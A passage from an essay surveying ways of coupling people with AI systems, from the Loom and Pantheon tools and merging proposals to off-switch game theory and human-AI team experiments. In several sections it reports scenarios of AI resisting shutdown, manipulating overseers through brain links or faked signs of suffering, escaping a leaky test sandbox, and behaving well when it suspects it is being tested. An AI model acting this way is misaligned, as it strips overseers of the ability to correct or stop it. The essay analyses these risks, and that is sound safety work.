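2. Loom gets several continuations from the model and shows them as branches of a tree.
3. She drops the branches that have lost the point and picks one to continue.
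4. She edits the text where she wants to, sometimes by adding only half a sentence or a single word.
5. She repeats this, and can return to any earlier point and grow a different branch.

At each branching point, janus usually generates fewer than five continuations but sometimes about a hundred, and seldom goes more than a paragraph before branching again. The largest of these trees has about 10,000 pages, with one branch of about 300 pages. Most of the steering comes from choosing among the continuations, and janus writes little of the text.

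Selection works as steering because the chosen text becomes part of what the model continues from. If p(x) is the probability that the model offers a continuation x, and s(x) is the probability that the user keeps it, then the chance that the text she keeps is x is proportional to

p(x) × s(x).

A person who steers a model by choosing among its continuations can't select an idea that the model never generates. If one continuation in a hundred contains the idea she needs, she has about a 5% chance of seeing it in five continuations and about a 63% chance in a hundred. She could also type the idea in herself, but only if she has already thought of it.

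The human also supplies the goal, the memory of where the work is going, and the check against reality. This requires knowledge of the subject, because a user who knows little about it will struggle to write a good opening or notice when the model has made something up. *The Compleat Cybornaut* says that "GPTs augment sapience, they don’t cure ignorance". It adds that the method suits fiction, where an odd turn can become part of the story, better than scientific papers, where one false claim can spoil everything after it. Kees and his co-authors consider the method unsuited to technical alignment research, which is awkward because it was invented to speed up alignment research, but they see room for it in surveying literature, choosing methods and writing up results.

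Kees and janus say the evidence for the method is largely anecdotal. By janus's account, GPT-3 was too weak to help much with alignment research directly, and the gains were indirect. In 2020, for example, janus was writing about why models do better when they reason step by step, two years before most people recognised it.

Like the supporters of merging, Kees and janus want more bandwidth between the person and the machine. They would get it first from better software and training, and perhaps later from eye tracking or scalp recordings of brain activity. They call these later steps extremely speculative.

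### Pantheon

In *Pantheon Interface* (2024), Kees and Sofia Vanhanen describe a tool in which the AI prompts the person instead of the other way around. The user types her thoughts one at a time, as if in a diary. AI characters called daemons read them and add comments or questions while she keeps writing. Each daemon sees her entries in that line of thought up to the one it is answering, but none of the daemons' comments. She can branch her thoughts, write her own daemons, and open any comment to see the steps that produced it.

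By default, a Pantheon daemon generates a long list of possible comments and then narrows it down to one, favouring surprise. Kees and Vanhanen did this because the daemons otherwise kept repeating themselves. One user looked through the discarded comments and thought many were better than those he had received, and one of the developers had noticed the same thing. In Loom the person discards the unwanted text, whereas in Pantheon the model discards most of it before the user sees anything. The user still chooses the topic and can ignore every comment, but Pantheon's stated purpose is to make her think in ways she wouldn't have on her own.

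Kees and Vanhanen had also hoped to rely on base models. They found prompts that produced interesting characters, but the characters produced nonsense when given a user's notes, which looked nothing like the prompts. So they used a chat model for the daemons and kept the base model for guessing the user's next thought. They built Pantheon as an experiment with no particular use in mind, and the uses they mention, such as keeping a journal or getting started on an empty page, come from their own experience.

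### Whether only the human steers

Kees and janus write that in a cyborg the human is in control because she is "the only one steering". A commenter called metasemi, who was enthusiastic about the proposal, replied that this is false unless qualified. The model also sets part of the direction whenever it produces text. Metasemi was unsure how different the human's and the model's roles are, and how well the difference would last as models improved.

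janus's account of inventing Loom supports this criticism. While janus was generating stories with GPT-3, a character interrupted a fight to describe a "Loom of Time" that weaves possible futures together. janus then forked the story and had another character ask about the device, and one of the resulting branches contained its operating manual. By then janus already wanted an interface that could save branches and show many continuations at once, but the name and much of the conception came from the model. janus also almost always expects the purpose of a piece of writing to change along the way. If steering means choosing the goal and direction, a person whose purposes keep changing in response to a model's text isn't doing all of it.

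The proposal needs only a weaker claim, that nothing in the loop besides the human works towards an outcome over many steps and corrects for the human's choices. A book, for example, can change what a reader wants without steering her, because it doesn't adjust to what she does next. A base model comes fairly close to meeting this condition, but it isn't neutral. Kees and janus had argued that alignment researchers needn't care about the offensive output that worries companies. One commenter replied that a model which writes that men are doctors and women are nurses has a flawed picture of the world. A bias of this kind can appear in every branch, in which case choosing among the branches won't remove it.

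A predictor can also write characters who steer the story. The researcher Clément Dumas recalls janus's anecdotes about characters who produce a magic book, declare that its contents will shape the rest of the story, and write in it. Those words become part of the text that the model continues, so they do shape the story.

Another commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg she is part of. A defender agreed that this was critical and said the proposal's purpose was to keep the human fully in control. Someone else suggested that failure would look less like a power struggle and more like the emergence of a goal that neither the person nor the model had at the start. The same person thought the danger would develop gradually, because a cyborg with no agentic parts can't rapidly improve itself. The original post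 leaves a formal account of agency to future work and warns against relying entirely on researchers' good judgement. Until someone supplies that account, the main safeguard is the user's judgement, which the model's text may be changing.

A user called Flipnash, who had tried something similar, described losing any barrier between thoughts and generated text, being hurt by what characters said, and losing sleep. In reply, janus confirmed the experience and said that a good interface should produce it, because the interface should be "invisible". Seeing many continuations side by side had helped janus by showing how arbitrary each one was. Some still had an effect, however, and janus recommended the practice only for psychologically resilient people. Experiments on whether AI changes its users' beliefs give better evidence than these reports.

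### Speeding up the wrong research

The authors themselves call dual use the weakest link in their plan: a tool that helps people think about alignment could help others build more powerful AI. One commenter accepted that a passive AI helper was no more of an alignment risk than other technology, and named dual use as the real worry. (Others doubted that the method would speed up research much at all, since the human would set the pace.)

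Kees and janus hoped the method might help alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment research was wordier and more philosophical, while capabilities research relied more on trial and error. They didn't put much weight on this, because people who work by trial and error may have the most to gain from thinking better. They proposed avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, then restricting access if necessary, and abandoning the project if the risk grew too great. They conceded that these measures would probably become less effective as the method became more successful. When Kees and Vanhanen released Pantheon as open source the following year, they judged its possible harms to be fairly minimal.

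The record of a session creates a less obvious danger. It shows which branches a skilled person kept, which she dropped and where she intervened, so a developer could use it to train a model to make those choices without her. Kees and janus warn that this will always be tempting. Yet their longer-term plan includes tuning models on data from cyborg sessions so that a model fits its user better. Anyone following the plan would have to collect a detailed record of human steering and then not use it to automate that steering.

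### Now that companies sell models as agents

Companies now train their leading models to carry out tasks over many steps and sell them as agents. They have removed many of the differences between a predictor and an agent that Kees and janus hoped to preserve. This bears out the worry that developers would treat those differences as faults to fix, but it also makes the proposed remedy harder to use. *The Compleat Cybornaut* expected that companies might release fewer leading base models and that open ones would remain available. It recommended treating cyborgism as a "practice" or "attitude" that could outlast any particular model.

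Predictors still exist, but people who use a chatbot may be dealing mainly with a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A user might hope to get the neutral predictor back by having a tuned model continue a document instead of chatting with it. On one reading that Dumas offers of an experiment in that paper, this wouldn't work, because the Assistant in Anthropic's Claude pushed the text towards outcomes it preferred even outside its own turn. That reading rests on one experiment, but if it is right, it counts against the claim that only the human steers.

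Some people now want an AI that is closely linked to its user but also has goals. *Guardian Angel*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, proposes an AI built around a single user that keeps learning from that person. It argues that chatbots have been disappointing at amplifying knowledge workers partly because their weights stay frozen after training. A user could still choose such an AI's aims and check its work, but her safety would depend on whether its goals matched hers, which Kees and janus's design was meant to avoid.

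### Mutual regulation within the pair

Gutoreva and colleagues accept that the AI will shape what the person thinks, which Kees and janus tried to rule out. They argue that safety has to come from how the person and the AI regulate each other, and that constraining the AI from outside can't achieve it.

The argument starts from System 0. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2), and System 0 is the work an AI does before either begins. A recommendation system, for example, infers what someone likes and selects what she will see, so it has narrowed her options before she starts to think. Ordinary oversight relies on a supervisor who can judge the AI independently. If the AI has changed how she looks for errors, she can no longer do that, and misalignment becomes a property of the person and the AI together.

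Gutoreva and colleagues want the human to remain responsible for goals, values and interpreting context, while the AI finds patterns, estimates probabilities and explores alternatives, with each limiting the other. The AI should show its sources, what it is paying attention to and how uncertain it is. It should also let the person compare several sources and prompt them to verify when the stakes are high. For example, a translator's assistant might mark a contract clause as doubtful, show her two renderings with a precedent for each, and let her choose. It would then adjust its later suggestions to her choices. This differs from cyborgism because control is shared. Their glossary defines co-regulation as a process in which "neither party fully controls the epistemic outcome".

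Proponents cite other people's research and some everyday examples as evidence. In neurofeedback, a device detects a person's brain state and shows it to her so that she can learn to regulate it. Some health apps estimate a user's state and use the estimate to time their prompts. Spotify's yearly summaries turn listening habits into a description that users accept as self-knowledge. These examples show that people are already in feedback loops with software and that the loops can affect them. They don't show that a well-designed loop is safer than outside limits. In neurofeedback, moreover, a clinician or researcher outside the loop usually chooses the target.

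They also answer the objection that a person and an AI adapt at very different speeds. They argue that people coordinate well with partners of unequal skill, citing studies of experts paired with novices. Both partners in those studies were human, so the results show that coordination doesn't require equal skill, but they are little evidence about a gap as wide as the one between a person and a model.

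Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework or directly tested System 0, and that they don't yet know how to measure co-regulation or the transfer of authority from person to machine. They also caution that claims developed with chatbots in mind may not hold for agents that work over long periods. This weakens their case, because they rely on such agents to argue that traditional supervision no longer works. Researchers could test the framework directly by planting errors in an AI's output and comparing people who use a co-regulating design with people whose AI works under outside checks.

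Even if that test went well, mutual regulation would help only where a person is present and wants the right things. It would do little about a user who means harm, or about an agent that works while its user sleeps. The claim that outside constraint can't deliver safety therefore goes too far. In places Gutoreva and colleagues make a milder claim, that alignment doesn't lie in the external control of either party alone. That leaves room for outside limits on the AI as well as better design of the human-AI pair.

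## The case for keeping people and AI systems separate

Many people who want to keep AI at a distance agree with Musk and Buterin that AI may become far more capable than any human, but they argue that a direct link to the brain is one of the last things people should give an AI whose goals might differ from theirs. They would rather have a person check the AI's work before anyone acts on it, and keep an off switch that works even if the AI doesn't cooperate.

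### What a link gives a misaligned AI

The pseudonymous writer niplav (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, collected arguments on both sides because most of the criticism existed only as short Twitter posts. niplav assumes that a powerful AI will be a maximiser, a system that pushes some score as high as it can. If that score conflicts with what a person wants, connecting her to the AI leaves the conflict in place and changes what the AI can do to her. With write access to her nervous system, the AI could try to take control of her and use her to start copies of itself on more powerful computers. People have some resistance to manipulation through speech because their ancestors lived among others who tried it, but they have had no comparable preparation for an attack on their neurons.

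The AI would also have a reason to get rid of her influence, because a person who can override a maximiser's plans keeps it from its highest score. So niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a maximiser. A comment under the essay quotes the researcher Carl Shulman making a similar point. He wrote that the plan needs an aligned AI to link with, which makes the link superfluous, and that an aligned AI could supply the interface later if people still wanted one. A reply to *We have to Upgrade*, an essay in favour of enhancing humans, also rejects giving an untrusted AI read-write access to brains, and adds that an AI that is trying to help will understand people perfectly well through speech. One commenter on Buterin's essay thought that anyone serious about preserving human values should start from people's lives as they are now and "first do no harm",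 rather than install the connectors and promise to preserve the values afterwards.

The danger depends on what kind of system someone connects to their brain, and on whether it can write to the brain or only read from it. niplav grants that this kind of takeover is no concern if the AI can only read, although it would learn about human psychology faster. The speech decoder that Card and colleagues studied only reads, and it has no aims that could conflict with its user's. Long, commenting on niplav's essay, quotes a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy which suggests that even a deep merge might leave a person with her original values if the artificial extension were built like the brain and integrated gradually, whereas a program very unlike a brain might replace them with "cyborg values".

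These replies are good for medical devices but weaker for Musk's proposal, which needs write access and a very capable AI. Reading alone isn't a complete protection either. As niplav points out, if a person inspects an AI's inner workings, a capable system could alter itself so that her tools show something meant to manipulate her, such as signs that it is suffering. But this could also happen through an ordinary screen, so people who supervise AI from a distance face the same problem.

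### What merging would consist of

niplav looked for a written account of how merging would make AI safe and couldn't find a clear one, which was worrying given that Musk had founded a company on the idea. The nearest thing was an analogy that Musk gave Urban. When the limbic system, which handles hunger and emotion, wants food, a person doesn't say that her limbic system is hungry. She says that she is. In the same way, Musk suggested, an AI could become a further layer of her mind, and when it solved a problem she would feel that she had solved it. niplav replies that the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with goals of its own. The analogy is also about how a merge would feel, and a person could feel that an idea was hers when the AI had chosen it for reasons she would reject.

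Since nobody else had filled in the details, niplav tried several versions.

- The person supplies the values. The AI shows her possible outcomes, she signals how much she likes each one, and it looks for ways to reach those she rates highest.
- The person replaces the part of the AI most likely to go wrong. She might do the long-term planning, for example, and leave the short-term planning to the machine.
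- The person can overwrite the AI's decisions whenever she likes. Used alone, this gives the AI a strong reason to remove her ability to do so.

niplav argues that "merging" with an AI mostly means interacting with it faster, since someone at a keyboard could probably do the same things more slowly. If no existing way of supervising an AI makes it safe, supervising it the same way but faster won't help much. An interface that made a person twice as good at supervision would lose its advantage once the AI became twice as capable.

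A supporter of merging can reply that early proposals are often vague, and that speed sometimes matters a great deal. niplav partly accepts this, writing that quantity "can have a quality of its own". After collecting the arguments, niplav raised an estimate of the value of this research by a factor of about 1.5. Buterin's incentive argument also still holds, because it depends only on a fast link. The identity argument is weaker. It bases safety on the person and the AI becoming one, but nobody has said what would have to be true of them for that to have happened.

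### Doubts that an interface would let people keep up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more practical doubt in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which a commenter quotes at length under *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. Implants can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. A patient with a severe disability might accept those risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return. Bostrom expects that benefit to be hard to provide, because most of what an implant could offer is available more cheaply through the eyes and hands. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a large area of brain tissue specialised for interpreting them. More data wouldn't make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved as well, and a device that did nearly all of the brain's work would be an artificial general intelligence,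 which wouldn't need to be inside a skull.

Commenters on that page objected that Bostrom's figure covers only the information a person takes in. People put out far less information than they take in, so an interface that reads from the brain might add more. One commenter also suggested that a human-machine hybrid could outperform both humans and machines while computers can replace only some of the brain's work.

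Critics of Neuralink have cited Bostrom's chapter to argue that interfaces won't help with alignment. niplav points out that Bostrom considers whether interfaces are a likely route to superintelligence, but doesn't specifically discuss whether the result would be aligned. An interface too weak to make anyone much smarter could still supply the brain data that Long wants for training AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, had doubts by 2008 about enhancing humans to keep pace with AI. He and Nate Soares repeat these doubts in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of their 2025 book. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. Such a horse is possible in principle, but nobody would have made one as fast as a car around the time cars arrived. To beat reading, an interface would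 have to correctly connect the knowledge it delivers to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores any of these. If they began to find out, AI developers might be the first to use the discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares still want humans enhanced, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but they don't think this can substitute for halting AI development.

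Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, estimates that enhanced people would keep up with advanced AI for no more than a few weeks or months. The AI half of a cyborg would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, until the pair was basically an AI system. He therefore thinks enhancement has to be useful early, by helping people make better decisions about the first such AIs. This forecast doesn't depend on the quality of the interface, so a breakthrough in electrodes wouldn't change it.

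### Independence and slack

A person who checks an AI's work is useful only if she can notice what the AI got wrong. Suppose a fraction e of its outputs contain a serious error, and she misses a fraction m of those errors. Then the share of outputs with an error that gets past her is

e × m.

In a hypothetical example, an AI makes a serious error in 5% of its outputs. A reviewer who works from her own sources misses 10% of these errors, so 0.5% of all outputs pass review with a serious error. A second reviewer, who formed her view of the problem with the AI's help, misses 80% because she now finds the AI's mistakes plausible. With her, 4% of outputs pass review with a serious error, eight times as many, although the AI is no worse. Baum and Laux's intensive-care clinician could be in the second reviewer's position, since her sense of which patients are in danger came partly from the warning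 system she oversees.

People also have more time to decide what to do with an output if they can inspect it before use. A publisher who receives a full translated novel can set it aside for a week, send it to a second translator, or throw it away. Someone whose passing thoughts go straight to an AI agent, as in Bashkansky's headband scene, has a few seconds at most.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a process tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little spare time, material or staff. A failure then reaches the next step before anyone can stop it. A loosely coupled process tolerates delays and substitutions. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that combined tight coupling with parts that interact in unexpected ways, and his main example was the nuclear power plant. He also warned that adding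 safety devices can make a system harder to understand.

Perrow's term describes how much slack a process has, whereas the tight coupling of a person and an AI describes how much they exchange and adapt to each other. A system can be tightly coupled in one sense but not the other. The man with the speech implant is very closely linked to his decoder, but he can correct a sentence on his screen, and usually little is lost if he takes a minute to do so. If a company lets one AI agent write code, a second approve it and a third install it, no person is in the loop, yet an error could reach customers before anyone noticed. Keeping people and AI apart therefore doesn't create slack by itself. Designers have to build delay into the process and accept slower work, and they could do the same in a Tightly coupled human-AI system.

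Separation can also leave the overseer without enough information to judge the AI's actions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about deleting files. A woman's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The wrong code does nothing useful on version 2.0 but crashes version 1.0. If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, she does best to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. So even an assistant with exactly her goals will sometimes act without her permission, because she lacks information that it has.

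If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. This is a fair argument for more communication between them. But Garber and colleagues also prove that adding a limited amount of communication can make the best-performing assistant defer less often, leaving the human with fewer of the decisions even though the expected result improves or stays the same.

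### When an AI knows a person too well to ask

Some researchers hope to build AI that tries to satisfy a person's preferences while remaining unsure what they are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out why such an AI might let her turn it off. A robot has a plan that is worth U to her, where U may be negative. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and wait. If she approves the plan exactly when it isn't bad for her, the robot's expected gain from waiting is

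Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Δ is never negative, because she blocks only the plans that would hurt her. But it falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does. A robot that is sure what she wants learns nothing by asking.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and it thinks her benefit could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose the assistant is more confident that she will like the hotel and puts her benefit between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40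 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still has a reason to ask, but the gain from asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

Alice's answers might also mislead, because the assistant mishears her or because she is fooling herself. Neth calculates that in the confident case, the assistant does better to book without asking if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. The same method gives the other thresholds in the table. The middle row is an added case where the assistant's average guess is the same as in the top row, but brain recordings have narrowed the range.

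| Alice's benefit, as the assistant sees it | Value of booking at once | Value of asking first | Share of misleading answers above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |

An interface that recorded Alice's reactions all day would be very good at narrowing the range. That makes brain data attractive as a training aid, but a narrower range would also give the assistant less reason to let her stop it.

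Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents a sharper form of this worry. Even while it is still uncertain about people's values, an AI that expects to learn them by watching people may prefer to avoid being switched off now, finish learning, and then act on what it has learned. If its way of learning eventually leads to the wrong values, its present uncertainty offers little protection.

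One can reply that an AI that knows what Alice wants should sometimes ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt list conditions under which a preference-learning AI would obey a shutdown request, and one of them is that it knows the person's values. More data could help it learn those values. A clearer channel might also reduce misleading answers, although it wouldn't cure self-deception. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have disagreed about whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is desirable or a flaw.

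The reply works only if the AI has learned correctly, and people want an off switch mainly for when it hasn't. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models an AI with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of the cases with an error, the AI does something that causes the person a loss of 50, whatever she tells it. Her average loss from this across all cases is 2.5, more than the 2 she could gain at best. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty reward function gives the AI no reason to obey it. If the designers hard-code the AI to stop when told, she can expect to gain 0.9. This benefit disappears if the AI can avoid situations in which she could give the command.

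Carey's result suggests a compromise in which an AI could learn any amount about a person, provided that the mechanism for stopping it doesn't depend on what it has learned and that it can't work around that mechanism. Keeping the AI ignorant isn't a reliable fix, since Garber and colleagues found cases in which an AI with less information defers less. All these results concern idealised agents that maximise expected value, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to that. The results show how trying to make an AI safe through knowledge of its user can fail, but they don't predict what any current chatbot would do with a brain recording.

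### Separation in practice

K. Eric Drexler described one version of separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that highly capable AI could be a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and then stops, rather than a single agent with long-term goals. A city planning a bridge might get designs from several services, have others look for weaknesses, and leave the choice to engineers and elected officials. None of the services would need to have the goal of getting the bridge built. Because people could run the design and review services separately, a fault in one wouldn't automatically appear in the other.

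In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of how uncertain they were. Scientists could use it in their research, and it could also act as a guardrail for other AIs. Before an agent did something, the Scientist AI would estimate

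P(harm | proposed action, data),

the probability of harm given the action and everything known so far, and the system would block the action if the number was above a limit that people had set.

Like Kees and janus, Bengio and colleagues want an AI without goals, but in their plan the human receives an answer she can examine instead of choosing among continuations every few seconds. Their plan also faces Kees and janus's objection that a system good enough at hard questions may need much of what makes an agent dangerous. A user could also turn a harmless predictor into an agent by putting it in a loop that asks it what to do next and then carries out the answer. Drexler's services face a commercial version of the same problem, because customers often prefer one agent that handles everything. The leading companies have mostly built agents, so neither proposal describes the separated systems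 that people use in 2026.

### The risks of separated agents

Keeping an agent separate from people protects them only if the barrier between them works. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills in what it believes is a sealed simulation, and tells the agent so, but someone has left the test connected to the internet. The agent could then break into a stranger's computers while doing the task it was given. An agent intent on its task might continue despite signs that the simulation isn't sealed.

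Supervising such agents from outside is also difficult. Some recent models have said they suspected they were being tested, and good behaviour in a suspected test is a less reliable guide to how a model will behave elsewhere. This weakens the case for separation, because an outside supervisor has little evidence beyond tests and whatever record the system leaves of its work. Someone working alongside the agent all day would see more of its ordinary behaviour, but would still judge it mostly by what it chose to show them.

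## Whether a closely linked human still improves the result

A publisher who can get a good translation from an AI alone will keep paying a human translator to work with it only if the translator improves the books, or if a law or contract requires one. The same goes for a reviewer who checks an agent's code and for a healthy person with a brain implant. If the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, most companies will eventually drop the person, however safe the arrangement was. Buterin's incentive argument for faster interfaces therefore holds only if working with a human is at most a small disadvantage compared with using the AI alone.

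Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. It is easy to confuse with the weaker result that the AI improves the human's performance. Suppose a translator gets 60% of difficult passages right by herself and 75% with an AI's help. The AI has helped her, but if it gets 80% right by itself, the translation is worse with her involved than if the AI had worked alone.

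### Experiments on people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that allow both comparisons. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. To put tests with different scoring on one scale, they used a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly

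g = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against whichever does better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
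| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Malone said in comments published by MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better. The measured gain over humans alone may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers more readily publish studies showing such a gain. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

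One experiment in their collection shows how a person can either add to an AI's accuracy or reduce it. Its researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In each case the pair's accuracy was

AI's accuracy + share of errors the person corrected − share of right answers she spoiled.

The AI alone was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people alone were right 55% of the time. Together they reached 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone, so people introduced more errors than they corrected. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone also scored 73%, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They offer this as a hypothesis, though it fits the last two rows of the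 table well.

Showing people the AI's explanation and showing them how confident it was are both popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference on average. Dividing the work in advance, so that each partner does only the parts it is better at, may be more promising. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to be strong evidence.

These results bear only indirectly on tight coupling. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, which usually involves far less exchange than branching and editing a text every few seconds. The selection rule also excluded any task that one partner can't do alone, which rules out the speech implant because its decoder produces nothing without the man's brain signals. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide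 to any particular design.

The studies are also old by the standards of AI. About 85% of the effects came from decision tasks and only about 10% from creating things, which is now a common use of language models. The positive result for creation could be due to chance. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the last row of the table, with the largest losses, probably describes more work in 2026 than it did in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that average accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so even a person who lowers it slightly may be worth keeping if she prevents a few very serious errors.

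### Designing for complementarity

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test on tasks that resemble supervising AI. The 3,957 items involved judging, for example, whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was lying and whether a factual answer was right. They recruited 416 people online, took the most common answer from three of them for each item, and compared it with the answers of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

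Unaided people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which answer to pick would have been right on 78.0%. People also made a better second opinion than another model did, because the errors of people and AI were less correlated (0.41) than those of Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). The researchers chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, which leaves room for people to contribute, so the figures don't show how much people can add in general.

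They then tested two ways of helping people. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini broke the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first method, and on those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. People's accuracy rose on the items that the models got right, where human input wasn't needed.

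Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items. If people are right on 20.6% of those, they can correct it on about 7% of all items instead of 12.7%, and the best possible combined score falls from 78% to about 72%. Sonnet's help left people's own accuracy almost unchanged but cut what they could add to Sonnet's accuracy by nearly half.

Choosing between the human's and the model's finished answers didn't improve the result either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing, with several rules for deciding when to take the human's answer. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test in each case, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or model alone, whichever was better. Confidence was a weak guide because both people and models were often sure of wrong answers.

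This does not prove that AI help makes people less useful. The raters were online workers, not specialists, and Shi and colleagues call the comparison between helped and unhelped groups observational. The second method also rarely gave people much to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them the AI's, and they cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them evidence without a verdict. Both approaches loosen the link between person and AI during judgement, but a design could still keep it close at other times, such as while the person gathers material.

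### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working together on a task with a clear score. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. The following year in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in a rapid match a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov said this was because the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

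In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any mixture of people and programs. Grandmasters entered with strong computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran several programs on three ordinary machines. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov attributed their win to their method. They were good at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at comparing the results. He also wrote that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

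Teams of people and chess programs probably had a real advantage over programs alone for somewhere between ten and twenty years. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the best programs of the time. Programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. Correspondence players may consult computers for days over a move, and nearly all games between the best of them now end in draws. It is hard to say exactly when people stopped adding anything, because organisers largely gave up freestyle tournaments and draws hide small differences in skill.

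Some researchers who work on AI strategy expect other fields to follow a similar course. They say a field starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform AI. It may then enter a "cyborg period", when people and AI have different strengths and mixed teams outperform either alone. In the AI period that follows, the human contribution is negligible or negative. They say global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades, and in early 2023 they placed programming, trading and visual art in one too. They think some fields might skip the cyborg period and others might never leave it.

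They argue that these periods could matter a great deal even if they are short, because mixed teams would be more powerful than people had ever been and people would still have a say in what the teams did. The order of the fields would matter too, since people would have more chance to agree on limits if AI improved their ability to coordinate before it sped up AI research.

The scheme is useful but a little too simple. A field contains many tasks, and AI may overtake people at one of them years before another. Chess also has a limit, perfect play, while research has none and leaves more room for unusual ideas. In chess, people ran out of useful corrections, but the results of Shi and colleagues suggest that a cyborg period can end before that happens. People in the supervision tasks still had many useful corrections to offer, but nobody could reliably pick them out.

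### When the person is the slow step

A person who improves the result may still cost too much time. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs running on several processors, shows how the slow part of a job limits the whole. If human steps take a share h of the original time and AI does everything else k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

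1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

Suppose a job takes an hour and 12 minutes of it are human steps, so that h is 20%.

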